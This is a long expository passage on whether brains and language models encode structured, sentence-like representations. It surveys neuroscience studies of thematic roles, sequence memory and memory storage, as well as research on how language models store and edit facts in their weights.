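This reply depends on treating a premise as a standing belief. Chalmers places standing beliefs in the model's weights but active judgments in its activations, and Gottlieb and colleagues count judgments as thoughts. When a model reads where Alice lives, the information affects its answer without changing the weights, so it might serve as a premise. The comparison with conditioning also concerns how a habit develops more than how it works. A student drilled in algebra with praise and criticism may still end up following a rule.

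Language models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fail to infer that B is A, a weakness that researchers call the reversal curse. Borazjanizadeh and McClelland (2025), in *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts*, regard it as a sign that standard transformers do not form consistent representations of things and events. Their case is stronger for facts a model learns in training than for facts it reads in a passage, since a model that has just read that Ann loves pie can usually say both what Ann loves and who loves pie.

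Thought Gestalt is a network that condenses each sentence into a single vector and consults the vectors for up to 40 earlier sentences as it predicts the next one. Training adjusts these vectors to make later predictions more accurate. After training on 50 million tokens, the network predicted new text slightly better than a comparable version of GPT-2. In a separate comparison, GPT-2 needed at least a third more parameters to match it. Thought Gestalt also improved faster than GPT-2 on a test of reversing statements about fathers and sons. The sentence vectors evidently contain useful information, but we can't tell from these tests whether a vector has separate parts for the father and the son.

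## How brains may mark who did what to whom

Experimenters can move a tag from Alice to Bob inside a language model and see whether the answer changes. Nobody can do this in a human brain, so neuroscientists record activity while people think about events that differ only in who does what. "The truck hit the ball" and "the ball hit the truck" contain the same words, but people understand the difference, so their brains must register it somehow. Brains might use reusable parts, such as a pattern for the truck as the thing that hits, or an unrelated pattern for each event.

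### Neighbouring patches of temporal cortex

Linguists call the one who acts in an event the agent, and the one acted on the patient. In *An architecture for encoding sentence meaning in left mid-superior temporal cortex* (2015), Steven Frankland and Joshua Greene looked for brain activity that distinguishes the two. Frankland told the Harvard Gazette (2015) that it had seemed "a pretty good bet" that brains work this way, but there had been little direct evidence.

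The agent usually comes first in an English sentence, so a region that only tracked word order could seem to track agents. Researchers can use passive sentences to distinguish word order from role. *Neural encoding of semantic structures during sentence production* gives the example of "the surfer sees the violinist" and "the surfer is seen by the violinist", which have the same nouns in the same order but opposite roles. Frankland and Greene used active and passive versions of their sentences, and counted two sentences as the same if they described the same event.

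In the first experiment, activity in a region along the upper side of the left temporal lobe distinguished sentences from versions with the roles swapped. It also predicted how the amygdala, a structure involved in emotion, responded to pairs such as "the grandfather kicked the baby" and "the baby kicked the grandfather", where a reader's feelings depend on who kicked whom. This is some evidence that another part of the brain uses the information about roles, although a third region could have influenced both.

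The second experiment looked for agents and patients separately. Twenty-five people read 60 statements that combined the nouns "man", "girl", "dog" and "cat" with five verbs, such as "chased" and "bumped". Each statement appeared six times. A classifier trained on the trials with four of the verbs then had to identify the agent, or the patient, in trials with the fifth. It could do this reliably only if the brain activity for a dog as agent was similar whether the dog was chasing or bumping.

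The classifier identified agents but not patients better than chance in one patch of the region, and patients but not agents in the patch beside it. Frankland and Greene compared the patches to a computer's data registers, memory slots that each hold the current value of one variable. On this account, the brain marks a noun's role by where its pattern occurs. Dennett had suggested that brain words might differ in this way, by location instead of shape.

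The effects were very small. In *Distributed neural encoding of binding to thematic roles*, Lalisse and Smolensky (2021) report that the classifier beat the 25 per cent expected from guessing by no more than one percentage point in either patch. Such small effects are common in brain imaging and can be reliable over many trials, but they leave many questions unanswered. The scanner measured blocks of tissue about 1.5 millimetres across, and each image averaged activity over the seven and a half seconds after the sentence disappeared. A block with some neurons for agents and others for patients could look the same as a block whose neurons all handled both.

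### A second look at the same scans

Smolensky had reason to doubt that each role has its own patch, since words in different roles share the same units in a tensor product. Lalisse and Smolensky pointed out that a classifier designed to detect only patients treats the effects of agents as noise. It could miss patients altogether in a patch that responds strongly to agents and weakly to patients.

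They therefore predicted the activity for each whole event by adding a pattern for its agent to a pattern for its patient. To identify the agent in a new trial, they added the correct patient's pattern to the pattern for each of the four possible agents and chose the agent whose sum best matched the recorded activity. They identified patients in the same way.

| Patch | Noun to identify | Modelling that noun alone | Modelling both nouns |
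|---|---|---|---|
| Agent patch | agent | 25.6% | 26.1% |
| Agent patch | patient | 25.6% | 26.3% |
| Patient patch | agent | 25.9% | 26.0% |
| Patient patch | patient | 26.5% | 27.3% |

Every score in the last column was significantly above chance, but only one of the scores for single nouns was. Lalisse and Smolensky concluded that both patches carry information about both roles, in a form "quite unlike the data registers of a computer". They described the analysis as exploratory and did not correct for the number of tests they ran.

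A patch could also pass this test if its activity reflected which two nouns were present but not their roles. Suppose the activity indicates a dog and a man. Given that the dog is the patient, the man must be the agent, so the method would get the right answer even though the activity carried no information about roles. One check is to use the patterns fitted to patients to identify agents, which shouldn't work if the patterns are specific to their roles. With both patches combined, this worked slightly, at 25.9 per cent, but using the agent patterns to identify patients did not work.

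Lalisse and Smolensky suggest that the patterns for patients may contain a component for the noun itself, whatever its role, and they call the evidence for role-specific patterns equivocal. Such a component would fit the view that brains contain words, since a word should stay the same in either role. But that view also requires something to mark the role, and the reanalysis weakens the evidence for such a marker.

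Anderson et al. (2018) also found evidence that the same brain areas represent words in different grammatical roles. Regions of the left temporal, parietal and frontal lobes encoded word meanings in every grammatical position the study tested.

### Agents in general and chasers in particular

A brain could represent a woman as agent with the same pattern whatever she does to someone, or it could use narrower patterns, such as one that recurs only when she chases someone. In *Two Ways to Build a Thought*, Frankland and Greene (2020) looked for both kinds of pattern in 48 people who read sentences such as "the moose surprised the crow". The 240 sentences described every way six animals could act on one another with eight verbs. The readers had probably never seen these sentences before, since a web search found none of them. The researchers fitted statistical models to the brain activity for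 200 sentences and used them to predict the activity for the other 40.

Narrow roles predicted activity in a region near the front of the brain, the anterior-medial prefrontal cortex, which also distinguished sentences from their reversals. In the temporal region from the 2015 study, broad roles predicted activity better. A search of that region found a cluster where activity fitted the broad roles, but the effect fell just short of statistical significance in a follow-up comparison. Activity in a nearby area varied with the verb in the sentence. Together, these areas may register who acted, who was acted on and what the action was.

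Verbs of experience helped separate meaning from grammar because their subject can either cause a change, as in "the hawk frightened the moose", or undergo it, as in "the hawk noticed the moose". In the temporal region, a model that grouped the animals by who caused the change predicted activity, while one that grouped them by subject and object did not. But the difference between the two models was not significant, so this is only a hint that the region represents events rather than sentences.

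The evidence that each role has its own patch is mixed. In the supporting information for their 2015 paper, Frankland and Greene reported that part of this newer data replicated the original finding. In the full analysis, information about agents and patients again appeared in neighbouring patches with the same layout. But the patches did not differ significantly in which role they encoded, and Frankland and Greene accept that the results do not support the stronger claim that each patch is specific to one role.

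Even a clear success for broad roles would not show that the brain reuses the same representation of an animal across roles, as a language of thought requires. The model has a separate term for each animal in each role, so it would fit equally well if the brain's pattern for the moose as agent had nothing in common with its pattern for the moose as patient. Such patterns would be like the "John-agent" and "John-patient" units that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised.

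*A Model for Structured Information Representation in Neural Networks of the Brain* describes a network that avoids this problem. One set of neurons encodes a word's identity the same way in every role, and connections link these neurons to other areas that represent roles such as agent and patient. If the temporal region contained the role areas, a classifier could read a word's role there but not from the neurons that encode its identity. A brain that worked this way could produce the 2015 results, but those results don't show that brains work this way.

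Everyone in these experiments was also reading English, so the patterns might come from understanding sentences, and thought itself might take some other form. Frankland and Greene cite evidence that nearby regions carry information about who did what to whom when people watch videos, and that damage to the temporal region impairs tasks that involve assigning roles. The evidence from damage is the closest thing here to an intervention, and it suggests that the brain uses this region. The videos may not exclude language, because people may silently describe what they see.

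### A plane for each place in a sequence

Monkeys can't describe a task to themselves in English, and researchers can record from their individual neurons. Xie, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Geometry of sequence working memory in macaque prefrontal cortex*, trained two macaques to remember short sequences. Each monkey saw two or three dots appear one after another, each at a different one of six places on a ring. After a delay of 2.5 to 4 seconds, it had to look at those places in the same order. The researchers recorded 5,325 neurons with a microscope that detects changes in the fluorescence of active cells. They analysed the last second of the delay, when the monkey had to rely on memory.

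A small example shows how a population of neurons could store such a sequence. Suppose there are only two places, right and top, written as (1, 0) and (0, 1). A memory with four numbers can keep the first item in its first two numbers and the second item in its last two. Now suppose the memory is made of neurons that each add two of these numbers.

| Sequence | The four numbers | Neuron A: first plus third | Neuron B: first plus fourth |
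|---|---|---|---|
| right, then top | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| top, then right | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |

Neuron A responds to "right" in either position, so its response doesn't distinguish the sequences. Neuron B prefers "right" as the first item but "top" as the second. Neither neuron is specific to one position, but a later stage could compute all four numbers from enough neurons like these.

The possible activity patterns for the first item form one subspace, and those for the second item form another. Changing the first item moves the activity only along directions in the first subspace. If the subspaces are at right angles, a later stage can read one item and ignore the other. Each subspace therefore serves as a role. In the terms used for language models, this arrangement is a tensor product whose role vectors are at right angles.

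Xie and colleagues found that, in the monkeys, each position in the sequence had its own two-dimensional subspace, or plane, and the three planes were almost at right angles to one another. Within each plane, the six places formed a ring, as they did on the screen. The ring was smaller for later positions, which means the memory was weaker.

About a third of the neurons contributed to each plane, and many contributed to more than one. Some behaved like neuron B. One preferred place 6 for the first item, a spot between 4 and 5 for the second, and a spot between 3 and 4 for the third. This counts against an older theory in which each neuron has one preferred place, and whether an item comes first, second or third only strengthens or weakens the neuron's response.

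The planes also worked for new cases. A decoder trained on some sequences could read others left out of its training. One trained on two-item sequences could read the first two items of longer sequences, and vice versa. When a monkey saw 1, 3, 6 but recalled 2, 3, 5, a decoder trained on correct trials could still read the 3. None of this would be expected if the brain had a separate code for each whole sequence.

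The monkeys' mistakes suggest that their brains use this code. The planes for neighbouring positions overlapped more than those for positions further apart, especially late in the sequence. When the monkeys misplaced an item, they usually moved it to a neighbouring position, and they did this more often with later items. When they misremembered a place, the ring had almost disappeared. However, Xie and colleagues did not alter the activity, so the evidence that it controls behaviour is indirect.

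### The same item in different positions

A decoder that could identify the first item was almost useless for identifying the second, so place 5 produces different physical patterns when it comes first and when it comes second. The two patterns could still contain the recurring constituent that Fodor required, but only if something other than their physical form made them tokens of the same type.

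Xie and colleagues offer a candidate. They found that a single layout of the six places, with a different strength for each position, closely matched the activity in all three planes, with a similarity between 0.95 and 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. One could then identify place 5 in any plane by where it lies on the ring, just as one can find the same city on maps printed at different scales.

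If neighbouring places produce similar activity, three unrelated codes would each form a ring too, so the ring is not decisive. A harder test would leave out every trial with place 5 in the third position and try to predict the activity for that combination from the remaining trials, as McCoy and colleagues did with words and roles. Xie and colleagues left out whole sequences, so each place still appeared in each position in the decoder's training data. They suggest testing letters and numbers, which are not arranged in a ring.

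The clearest pictures of the planes also depend on averaging. Xie and colleagues combined neurons from 20 areas in one monkey and averaged their responses over many trials. In single trials from each small area, they could read the first item in 30 of 33 areas across the two monkeys, but later items in only 21. Some areas failed the tests with new cases, and the arrangement for three-item sequences was less clear in the second monkey. The combined data could therefore show a tidier structure than any small group of cells has.

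The planes may also be specific to this task. A monkey that has practised looking at targets in order might be holding a plan for its eye movements rather than a memory of what it saw. *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* simulates the experiment with a model that works out a plan from the targets and then maintains it. *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* notes that the subspaces for different steps of a sequence are not independent, because the correlations between neurons reflect the structure of the task even while the animal rests. If the planes are specific to the task, "third" may mean something like "where to look after the second target" rather than a role that any kind of item could fill. The planes also contain nothing that works as a verb or predicate.

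### Reversing the order

*Mental programming of spatial sequences in working memory in the macaque frontal cortex* (2024), by Zhenghe Tian, Liping Wang and colleagues, helps distinguish the memory of a sequence from the plan to reproduce it. The researchers showed monkeys a sequence, then gave them a cue to reproduce it either forwards or backwards, so the monkeys could not know before the cue which movement to make first. The researchers again found a separate subspace for each position.

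When the cue called for the reverse order, the items moved between the subspaces, and activity passed through additional, temporary subspaces on the way. Programmers often swap the values of two variables in a similar way, copying one value to a temporary variable so that it isn't lost.

Reversal depends on structure because it moves whatever is in one position to another. The monkeys' task was similar to that of Chalmers's network, which turned active sentences into passive ones, though researchers had taught the monkeys the rule.

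### Binding by timing

Christoph von der Malsburg proposed in 1981 that neurons could also mark what goes with what by firing at the same moment. If the brain represented a dog biting a man this way, the neurons for "dog" would fire together with those for "agent". A fraction of a second later, the neurons for "man" would fire with those for "patient", and the cycle would repeat. To represent the man biting the dog, the brain would only have to change which neurons fire together.

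In this scheme, the same neurons stand for the dog whether it bites or gets bitten, which is an advantage over having a separate pattern for each noun in each role. But each cycle has room for only a few distinct moments, so the brain could hold only a few bindings at once. The cycles would also be far too fast for functional magnetic resonance imaging to detect, so the studies of temporal cortex could not have found them.

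In some theories of memory for sequences, each item likewise has its own moment within a slow rhythm of three to eight cycles per second. Xie and colleagues found that a stable pattern of activity during the delay held the order, which could be read without using the activity's timing. They say a timing code might also exist, at a finer scale than they could measure.

Later work from the same laboratory suggests that rhythmic activity may help put each item in the right subspace, which then holds it there. In *Oscillatory control over representational geometry of sequence working memory*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report that rhythmic activity in macaque frontal cortex was linked selectively to the subspaces for different positions. They argue that this activity helps bind each new item to its position. The process broke down on trials when the monkeys made mistakes, and it extended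 to longer sequences.

### Whether only humans compress what they remember

Storing one item per plane takes as much room for a regular sequence as for an irregular one, but people can often store regular sequences more compactly. Suppose someone has to remember a path through the eight corners of an octagon, numbered in order around its edge. The path 1, 3, 5, 7, 2, 4, 6, 8 draws a square, then a second square shifted by one corner, so the person can remember a short rule with another rule inside it instead of eight separate items.

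In *Symbols and mental programs* (2022), Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues proposed that this ability sets humans apart from other animals. They hypothesized that people have several inner languages, for areas such as geometry, music and mathematics, and use them to encode a sequence or shape as a compact program. These languages are recursive, so a program can contain other programs. The shorter the program, the easier the sequence or shape should be to remember. On this view, other primates can store a sequence but lack a language for compressing it. Dehaene also co-authored Xie's paper, and having a separate plane for each position does not conflict with the proposal.

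One of its main supports is an experiment that Mathias Sablé-Meyer, Dehaene and others published in 2021. People and baboons saw six four-sided figures and had to find the one that differed in shape. The other five shared one of eleven shapes, ranging from a square to a figure with no equal sides, right angles or parallel sides. The researchers made the odd one out by moving one corner of that shape, always by the same amount. People found it much more easily when the shapes were regular. This was true of educated adults, French kindergartners, and Himba adults in Namibia who had not been to school. Baboons did no better with regular shapes, even after long training.

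A network trained to recognise images accounted for the baboons' results, while the human results required a model that listed discrete properties such as parallel sides. This shows that a symbolic model fits human behaviour but, as with the rule-learning experiments, it does not show that the brain contains the model's symbols. The baboons' results are also narrower than the hypothesis, because an animal could have inner symbols for food, movements or companions without having any for right angles. Macaques reused whole strokes to copy new figures, which suggests that some animals do have discrete units to combine, although those experiments did not show that the monkeys could put one program inside another.

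### Ingredients in the hippocampus

In *The neural ingredients for a language of thought are available* (2023), Nina Kazanina and David Poeppel reply to the objection that neurons could not plausibly implement the language of thought that Fodor hypothesized. They argue that brains had suitable machinery long before language. Their evidence comes mostly from the system that rodents use to navigate, which includes the hippocampus and neighbouring regions.

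Some cells there respond near any boundary, whether a wall or a drop, so they represent something more abstract than a particular sight. Others respond when the animal is at a certain distance and direction from any of many different objects. Such a cell resembles a relation with an empty place, like "just south of ___". Any object the animal meets can fill the place, so the relation doesn't depend on the object. Kazanina and Poeppel conclude that brains have the kinds of representation and computation that a language of thought requires.

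This answers the objection that such a language is biologically impossible, but it is far from showing that rats think in sentences. In the example, one of the two things being related is always the rat itself. Systematic thought requires the ability to represent both the box as south of a bottle and the bottle as south of the box, and a cell that registers that the rat is south of a box does not show that the rat has this ability.

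Frankland and Greene found that, as people read, one region of the hippocampus responded less similarly to sentences that shared a part, such as "the moose surprised the hawk" and "the moose surprised the cow", than to sentences without a shared part. The better their model predicted the prefrontal response to a sentence, the worse it predicted the hippocampal response. They suggest that the hippocampus separates similar events, which would help people remember them without confusing them. At least in this experiment, the region that reused parts of sentences was in the prefrontal cortex rather than the hippocampus.

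## Where a lasting memory could keep its symbols

The monkeys that memorised a sequence of dots had to hold it for only a few seconds. The review *Neurobiological Causal Models of Language Processing* lists several ways a brain might do this: neurons may keep firing, connections may change briefly, or neurons may become easier to excite for a while. These mechanisms may be enough to follow a sentence to its end. But while someone sleeps, these mechanisms would not preserve her belief that Lincoln was president.

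Defenders of the language of thought treat a longstanding belief as an enduring token, so something in the brain has to last as long as the belief does. This record need not look like a sentence. A compressed computer file looks nothing like the original text, but a program can rebuild the text from it. The record must still preserve the difference between "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", and some part of the brain must be able to read it.

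### Facts that an animal can calculate with

On the textbook view, the brain stores memories as associations by changing the strength of synapses, the junctions between neurons. A synapse generally becomes stronger when the neurons on both sides fire close together in time. The psychologist Randy Gallistel and Adam Philip King rejected this account in *Memory and the computational brain* (2009). They argued that memory has to store facts, such as distances and durations, in a form that later computations can use.

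*The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* (Gershman, 2022) describes experiments in which pigeons learned that two landmarks, A and B, were always in the same position relative to each other. The pigeons then learned where food was relative to A. When the experimenters later presented B alone, the birds searched in the right place.

Suppose that B is 30 centimetres east of A, and the food is 20 centimetres north of A. We can write these displacements as (30, 0) and (0, 20), with the distance east first. The route from B to the food is then

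(0, 20) − (30, 0) = (−30, 20)

or 30 centimetres west and 20 north. The bird never experienced this relation directly. It must have kept something equivalent to the two displacements, in a form that let it combine them.

Rats seem to combine durations too. In one experiment, an outcome came five seconds after a first signal ended. The rats were then given the first signal followed by a second, without the outcome. They later responded more strongly to the second signal, although only the first had ever preceded the outcome. This makes sense if they had remembered the delay and worked out that the second signal came closer to when the outcome was due.

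Synaptic strength seems a poor record of such facts because it depends on several things at once, including how often two events were paired and how much time separated them. Ten pairings at a long interval might leave a synapse as strong as five at a short one, so the strength alone would not reveal the interval. Gershman describes this as the difference between being sensitive to time and representing it.

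This is a good argument against storing a number in one synapse, but a weaker one against storing it in several. Suppose a neuron that responds to a landmark connects to four others, and only strong connections make them fire. If the first, third and fourth connections are strong, activating the landmark neuron produces the pattern 1011, which is eleven in binary. Another circuit could then add eleven to another number. Ordinary strengthening could even store the pattern if the first, third and fourth neurons were already firing when the animal saw the landmark. We would still have to explain how the brain puts the distance into such a pattern, gives each quantity its own place, and replaces an old value after a single journey.

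*Challenging neuroscience to explain cognition* (2010), a review of the book, argues that Gallistel and King attack a straw man. It points out that most cognitive neuroscientists already believe in representations, and that it is far from clear that the mechanisms they study are too weak. Gallistel has continued to argue his case, partly to defend Fodor. A common objection to Fodor's language of thought is that neuroscientists have found no physical symbols in the brain. In *The neurobiological bases for the computational theory of mind* (2018), Gallistel accepts that this objection would hold if lasting memories were changes in synaptic strength. The example with four connections suggests that he concedes too much.

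### A cell that learns an interval

The best evidence for storage inside a cell comes from the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. If a signal regularly comes 300 milliseconds before a threat to the eye, an animal learns to blink just before the threat is due. Large neurons called Purkinje cells control the timing. They normally fire constantly, which holds back the blink, but after training they pause at the right moment and the animal blinks.

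The usual explanation is that the signal sets off a changing pattern of activity in the neurons that feed into the Purkinje cell. Learning then alters the connections from whichever of these neurons are active when the threat arrives. Johansson, Jirenhed and colleagues (2014), in *Memory trace and timing mechanism localized to cerebellar Purkinje cells*, tested this in ferrets by removing the pattern. They bypassed the earlier neurons and sent identical, evenly spaced pulses through the fibres that connect directly to the cell, so the input carried no information about how much time had passed.

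*A Purkinje cell Timing Mechanism* (Johansson, 2015) reports pauses in 23 Purkinje cells, timed to learned intervals of 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. After training, the length of the signal did not affect the timing. A cell that had learned an interval of 150 milliseconds gave the same response to a burst lasting 17.5 milliseconds as to a train of pulses lasting 800. Blocking the nearby inhibitory neurons did not remove the pauses. One cell learned an interval of 200 milliseconds and was then trained on 350. It developed a second pause near the end of the new interval, which is hard to explain if learning just adjusts one delay.

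Gallistel, Johansson and colleagues later examined individual trials in *Quantitative properties of the creation and activation of a cell-intrinsic duration-encoding engram* (2022). The pause was a single unusually long gap between spikes. It started and ended later when the learned interval was longer, but a late start on a given trial did not predict a late end. They infer that the cell reads its record twice, once to begin the pause and once to end it.

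These experiments show that changes in synaptic strength cannot be the whole explanation, but the record might still be at the synapse. *A biochemical mechanism for time-encoding memory formation within individual synapses* (Mandwal, Orlandi and colleagues, 2021) models it as a chemical process there. An intact animal may also use timed patterns from the input neurons. The 2026 review *Cerebellar Time and Relative Time* still lists such patterns among the mechanisms of cerebellar timing.

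A stored interval is also not yet a symbol that the brain can calculate with. Johansson and Hesslow (2014), in *Theoretical considerations for understanding a Purkinje cell timing mechanism*, suggest that the cell contains a few kinds of molecular "timer units", each with its own delay, and that training selects a mixture of them, much as the eye represents many colours with three types of cone. They compare such a unit to a kitchen timer, which rings when the eggs are done. But a kitchen timer can't add the cooking time of the eggs to that of the rice. Nobody has shown that another part of the brain can add the Purkinje cell's interval to anything, as the pigeons seem to have done with distances.

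### Storage in molecules

Cells store genetic information in molecules, and some researchers think they store memories in a similar way. One candidate is RNA, a chain built from four kinds of unit. Each unit can carry two bits of information, and adding one uses a single molecule of the cell's fuel. Gershman cites estimates that changing a synapse uses about ten thousand times as much fuel and stores only four or five bits. Another candidate is the pattern of chemical marks on DNA, which affects how a cell uses its genes. If each site is either marked or unmarked, 30 sites can form 2³⁰ patterns, more than a billion.

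Synapses also seem too unstable to hold a memory for life. Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019), in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, note that for most synaptic proteins, half the molecules are gone within two to five days. But a pattern can outlast its materials if the cell keeps replacing them, just as a text survives recopying. The fruit fly is a harder case, because it can learn as a larva to avoid a smell and still avoid it as an adult, even though metamorphosis dismantles some of the synapses involved in learning about smells.

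Researchers have transferred learned responses between animals. In 2018 Bédécarrats and colleagues injected RNA from trained sea slugs into untrained ones, which then reacted more strongly to touch. Worms trained to avoid a dangerous bacterium pass the avoidance on to worms that eat their remains, and researchers have identified the small RNA responsible. Older experiments were less successful, and by one count only about half of the early studies in rodents found any transfer.

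These experiments transfer a stronger reflex or an aversion from one animal to another. An RNA molecule has discrete parts in a definite order, so it could in principle encode a sentence, but this doesn't show that any RNA molecule does. Gershman says the main gap is the "codebook", since nobody knows which molecular patterns would stand for what. A 2026 review, *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience*, likewise finds that the molecular account still needs substantial evidence about its mechanism.

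If memories are stored inside cells, it is puzzling that brains spend so much energy changing synapses. *Revisiting Gallistel's conjecture* (2016) describes one answer, that these changes help the brain efficiently use memories stored elsewhere. Gershman develops a similar idea mathematically. In his theory, molecules store a model of how hidden causes produce what the animal senses, while synapses store a quick method for guessing those causes from the sensations. The same optimisation process improves both the model and the method.

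This would explain why damaging synapses can hide a memory without destroying it. But Gershman calls the theory a sketch, and its least familiar step, in which molecules inside each cell signal how probable a combination of inputs is, has no direct support. The division between synapses and molecules may also be too sharp. *The Mechanical Basis of Memory* (Goult, 2021) proposes a binary code in the shapes of proteins that hold each synapse together, which would be a molecular code at the synapse.

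### Memory cells in mice

Unlike the molecular account, the synaptic account is supported by experiments that switch particular memories off and on. In 2014 Sadegh Nabavi and colleagues gave rats a fear memory, then used light to weaken the synapses involved, and the fear disappeared. It came back when they strengthened the same synapses. In another study, small outgrowths formed on the neurons of mice as they learned a movement, and erasing those outgrowths disrupted the skill.

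Researchers can also find the cells that took part in a memory. Strong activity switches on certain genes in a neuron. By linking a light-sensitive protein to one of these genes, researchers can make the cells that were active during learning respond to light. If a mouse receives shocks in one box and is later moved to a different one, activating the labelled cells with light makes it freeze as if it remembered the shocks. *Criteria for identifying the molecular basis of the engram (CaMKII, PKMzeta)* concludes that these cells either contain the memory or excite cells that do.

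In 2015 Tomás Ryan and colleagues combined this method with a drug that prevents synapses from strengthening. Mice given the drug just after training no longer showed fear in the box where they had been shocked, but they still froze when light activated the labelled cells. So the memory had survived without the strengthening that was thought to store it. Gershman takes this as support for storage inside cells. Pignatelli, Ryan and Tonegawa (2016), in *What is memory*, propose instead that the pattern of connections among the labelled cells stores the memory, with which cells connect mattering more than how strongly they do.

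Two further experiments suggest that such memories have parts. In 2013 Steve Ramirez, Xu Liu and colleagues labelled the hippocampal cells that were active while mice explored a harmless box. They reactivated those cells while giving the mice shocks somewhere else, and the mice later froze in the harmless box. The pattern for the box was now combined with a shock that never happened there. In 2014 Roger Redondo and colleagues replaced an existing combination. They taught male mice a fear, then reactivated the labelled hippocampal cells while the mice were with females. Activating these cells then attracted the mice instead of repelling them. The same procedure did not change the effect of labelled cells in the amygdala. The hippocampal cells therefore seem to represent the setting, which can be linked to good or bad events, while the amygdala cells are tied to one or the other.

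To work like a word, a part must keep its identity in new combinations. But the combination here may be only an association between a place and a feeling, which has no subject or predicate. Freezing doesn't show whether the mouse represents that a shock happened in the box, that one is about to happen, or just that the box is bad. To find sentence-like structure, researchers would need two memories with the same parts in different roles, such as mouse A chasing mouse B and B chasing A. They could then test whether one memory can be turned into the other.

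### Words nobody can find

The 2025 survey *What are memories made of* asked neuroscientists whether a specific memory, such as the route through a maze, could in principle be extracted from a static picture of an animal's whole brain, detailed down to individual molecules. About 46 per cent thought this was possible, and 32 per cent did not.

David Poeppel and the linguist William Idsardi titled a 2022 article "We don't know how the brain stores anything, let alone words". A speaker knows tens of thousands of words, and each links a sound to a meaning and to rules for its use. In the interview *Will we understand our brains*, Poeppel points to the clip on a pen cap and tells the interviewer that it is called a "blicket". The interviewer can now recognise the word, write it down and put it into sentences, but nobody can say what changed in his brain.

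Poeppel endorses the logic of Gallistel's argument but not any particular molecule. He also expects rapid progress on how the brain combines words, because experimenters can observe that process. They don't know how to begin studying storage. Poeppel and Nina Kazanina had argued that brains contain suitable ingredients for a language of thought, but such a system would be of little use if it couldn't store its symbols. Recordings of concept cells in human patients don't explain this storage, because they show when a cell fires but not what makes it still respond to the same person years later.

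### Facts in a network's weights

A language model's lasting information is in the weights of its connections, which normally stay fixed after training. When a model names the capital of France at the start of a new conversation, the fact must come from the weights. So connection strengths can store facts in a form that later computations can use, at least in an artificial network. Gallistel and King's argument can therefore apply only to the ways brains change their connections.

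About two thirds of the weights in a typical model of this kind are in its feed-forward layers, which process each activation vector separately. In 2021 Mor Geva and colleagues pointed out that such a layer works like a store of keys and values. If x is the activation vector that comes in, the layer's output is

f(k₁·x) v₁ + f(k₂·x) v₂ + … + f(kₙ·x) vₙ

Each key k is a list of weights that the layer compares with x. The function f reduces poor matches to zero or nearly zero. Each value v is another list of weights, which the layer adds to its output in proportion to how well the corresponding key matched. Geva and colleagues found that keys responded to recognisable patterns in text, some to text ending in a particular word and others, mostly in later layers, to a topic such as television shows. In the later layers, the values tended to favour words that would come next.

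A typical input activated hundreds of key-value pairs in a layer, and the word that scored highest in their sum was usually different from the word that scored highest in any single pair. The weights therefore do not resemble a box of index cards, with one fact in each pair.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower

In 2022 Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues tried to change single facts in GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model. They first gave it sentences about a subject such as the Space Needle, and added noise to the activity for the subject's name so that the model could no longer say where the Space Needle was. They then restored the original activity piece by piece. Restoring the activity in the middle feed-forward layers at the last part of the name helped most to recover the answer.

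Their editing method, called ROME, treats the second set of weights in such a layer as a store that turns a key for a subject into a value holding information about it. To make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the method changes the weights so that the tower's key produces a new value. The edited model then placed the tower in Rome when they reworded the question, and wrote passages that fitted the new location.

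A small example shows why this differs from rewriting a card. Let the key for the Eiffel Tower be (1, 0) and the key for the Louvre be (0.6, 0.8). The store multiplies each of its two weights by the matching number in the key and adds the results. A total of 1 means Paris, and −1 means Rome. The weights (1, 0.5) put both landmarks in Paris, since 1 × 1 + 0 × 0.5 = 1 and 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.

| Weights | Eiffel Tower | Louvre |
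|---|---|---|
| Original: (1, 0.5) | 1 | 1 |
| Smallest change that moves the tower: (−1, 0.5) | −1 | −0.2 |
| Change that also protects the Louvre: (−1, 2) | −1 | 1 |

The smallest change shifts the Louvre's stored location most of the way to Rome, because the two keys overlap. ROME uses statistics about other keys to choose a change that disturbs them as little as possible, as in the last row. But two weights aren't enough to protect a third museum as well. A real layer has far more weights, but it also stores far more facts, and those facts still share weights.

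A successful edit also doesn't show that the fact was stored where the edit was made, because changes at many points in a network can alter the same output. In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues found that the layers where restoring activity had the largest effect were often not the best ones to edit.

Later work by Geva and colleagues suggests that a model retrieves a fact in stages. Early and middle layers add many properties of the subject to its vector. Information about the relation, such as "is located in", travels separately to the end of the sentence, where later layers use it to select the required property. Evan Hernandez and colleagues found that, for some relations, a single linear map took the vectors of many subjects to the right answers. Such a map behaves somewhat like a predicate, because it makes the same contribution whatever the subject is. On this account, the model assembles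 "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" from a subject and a relation when it is needed, rather than storing the whole sentence in its weights.

### What follows from an edited fact

Dennett's scientist gave Tom a sentence about an older brother but not the other beliefs that should have come with it. In a 2024 study, Roi Cohen and colleagues tested language models for the same failure. If an edit makes Jack Depp the son of Johnny Depp, the model should also identify him as Lily-Rose Depp's brother. They checked thousands of edits for several kinds of consequence, including whether the new fact held under another name for the subject and whether unrelated facts stayed the same. Methods that changed the model's weights often failed to update the related facts. Stating the new fact in the text before the question worked best.

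Zexuan Zhong and colleagues had found the same weakness in 2023 with chains of facts. After an edit changed a model's answer to who the British prime minister was, the model could usually name the new one, but it did badly when asked who the prime minister was married to.

The order of a model's layers helps to explain this. To answer the question about the marriage, the model first has to work out who the prime minister is, and then retrieve a fact about that person. In 2024 Eden Biran and colleagues found that models often finish the first step too late, after activity has passed the layers that hold the information for the second. When they copied the intermediate result back into an earlier layer, the model could answer many of the questions it had got wrong. A program with a list of sentences could consult the list repeatedly, but a model can do something similar only by writing out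 its first answer and reading it back.

Under the reversal curse, a model can often recall a stored fact when given one of its terms but not the other. The fact could still be stored with the structure of a sentence. A telephone directory contains complete pairs of names and numbers, yet it is hard to find a name in it from the number alone. The comparison is limited, because a person could read the whole directory to find the number, while a model has no way to read through its weights.

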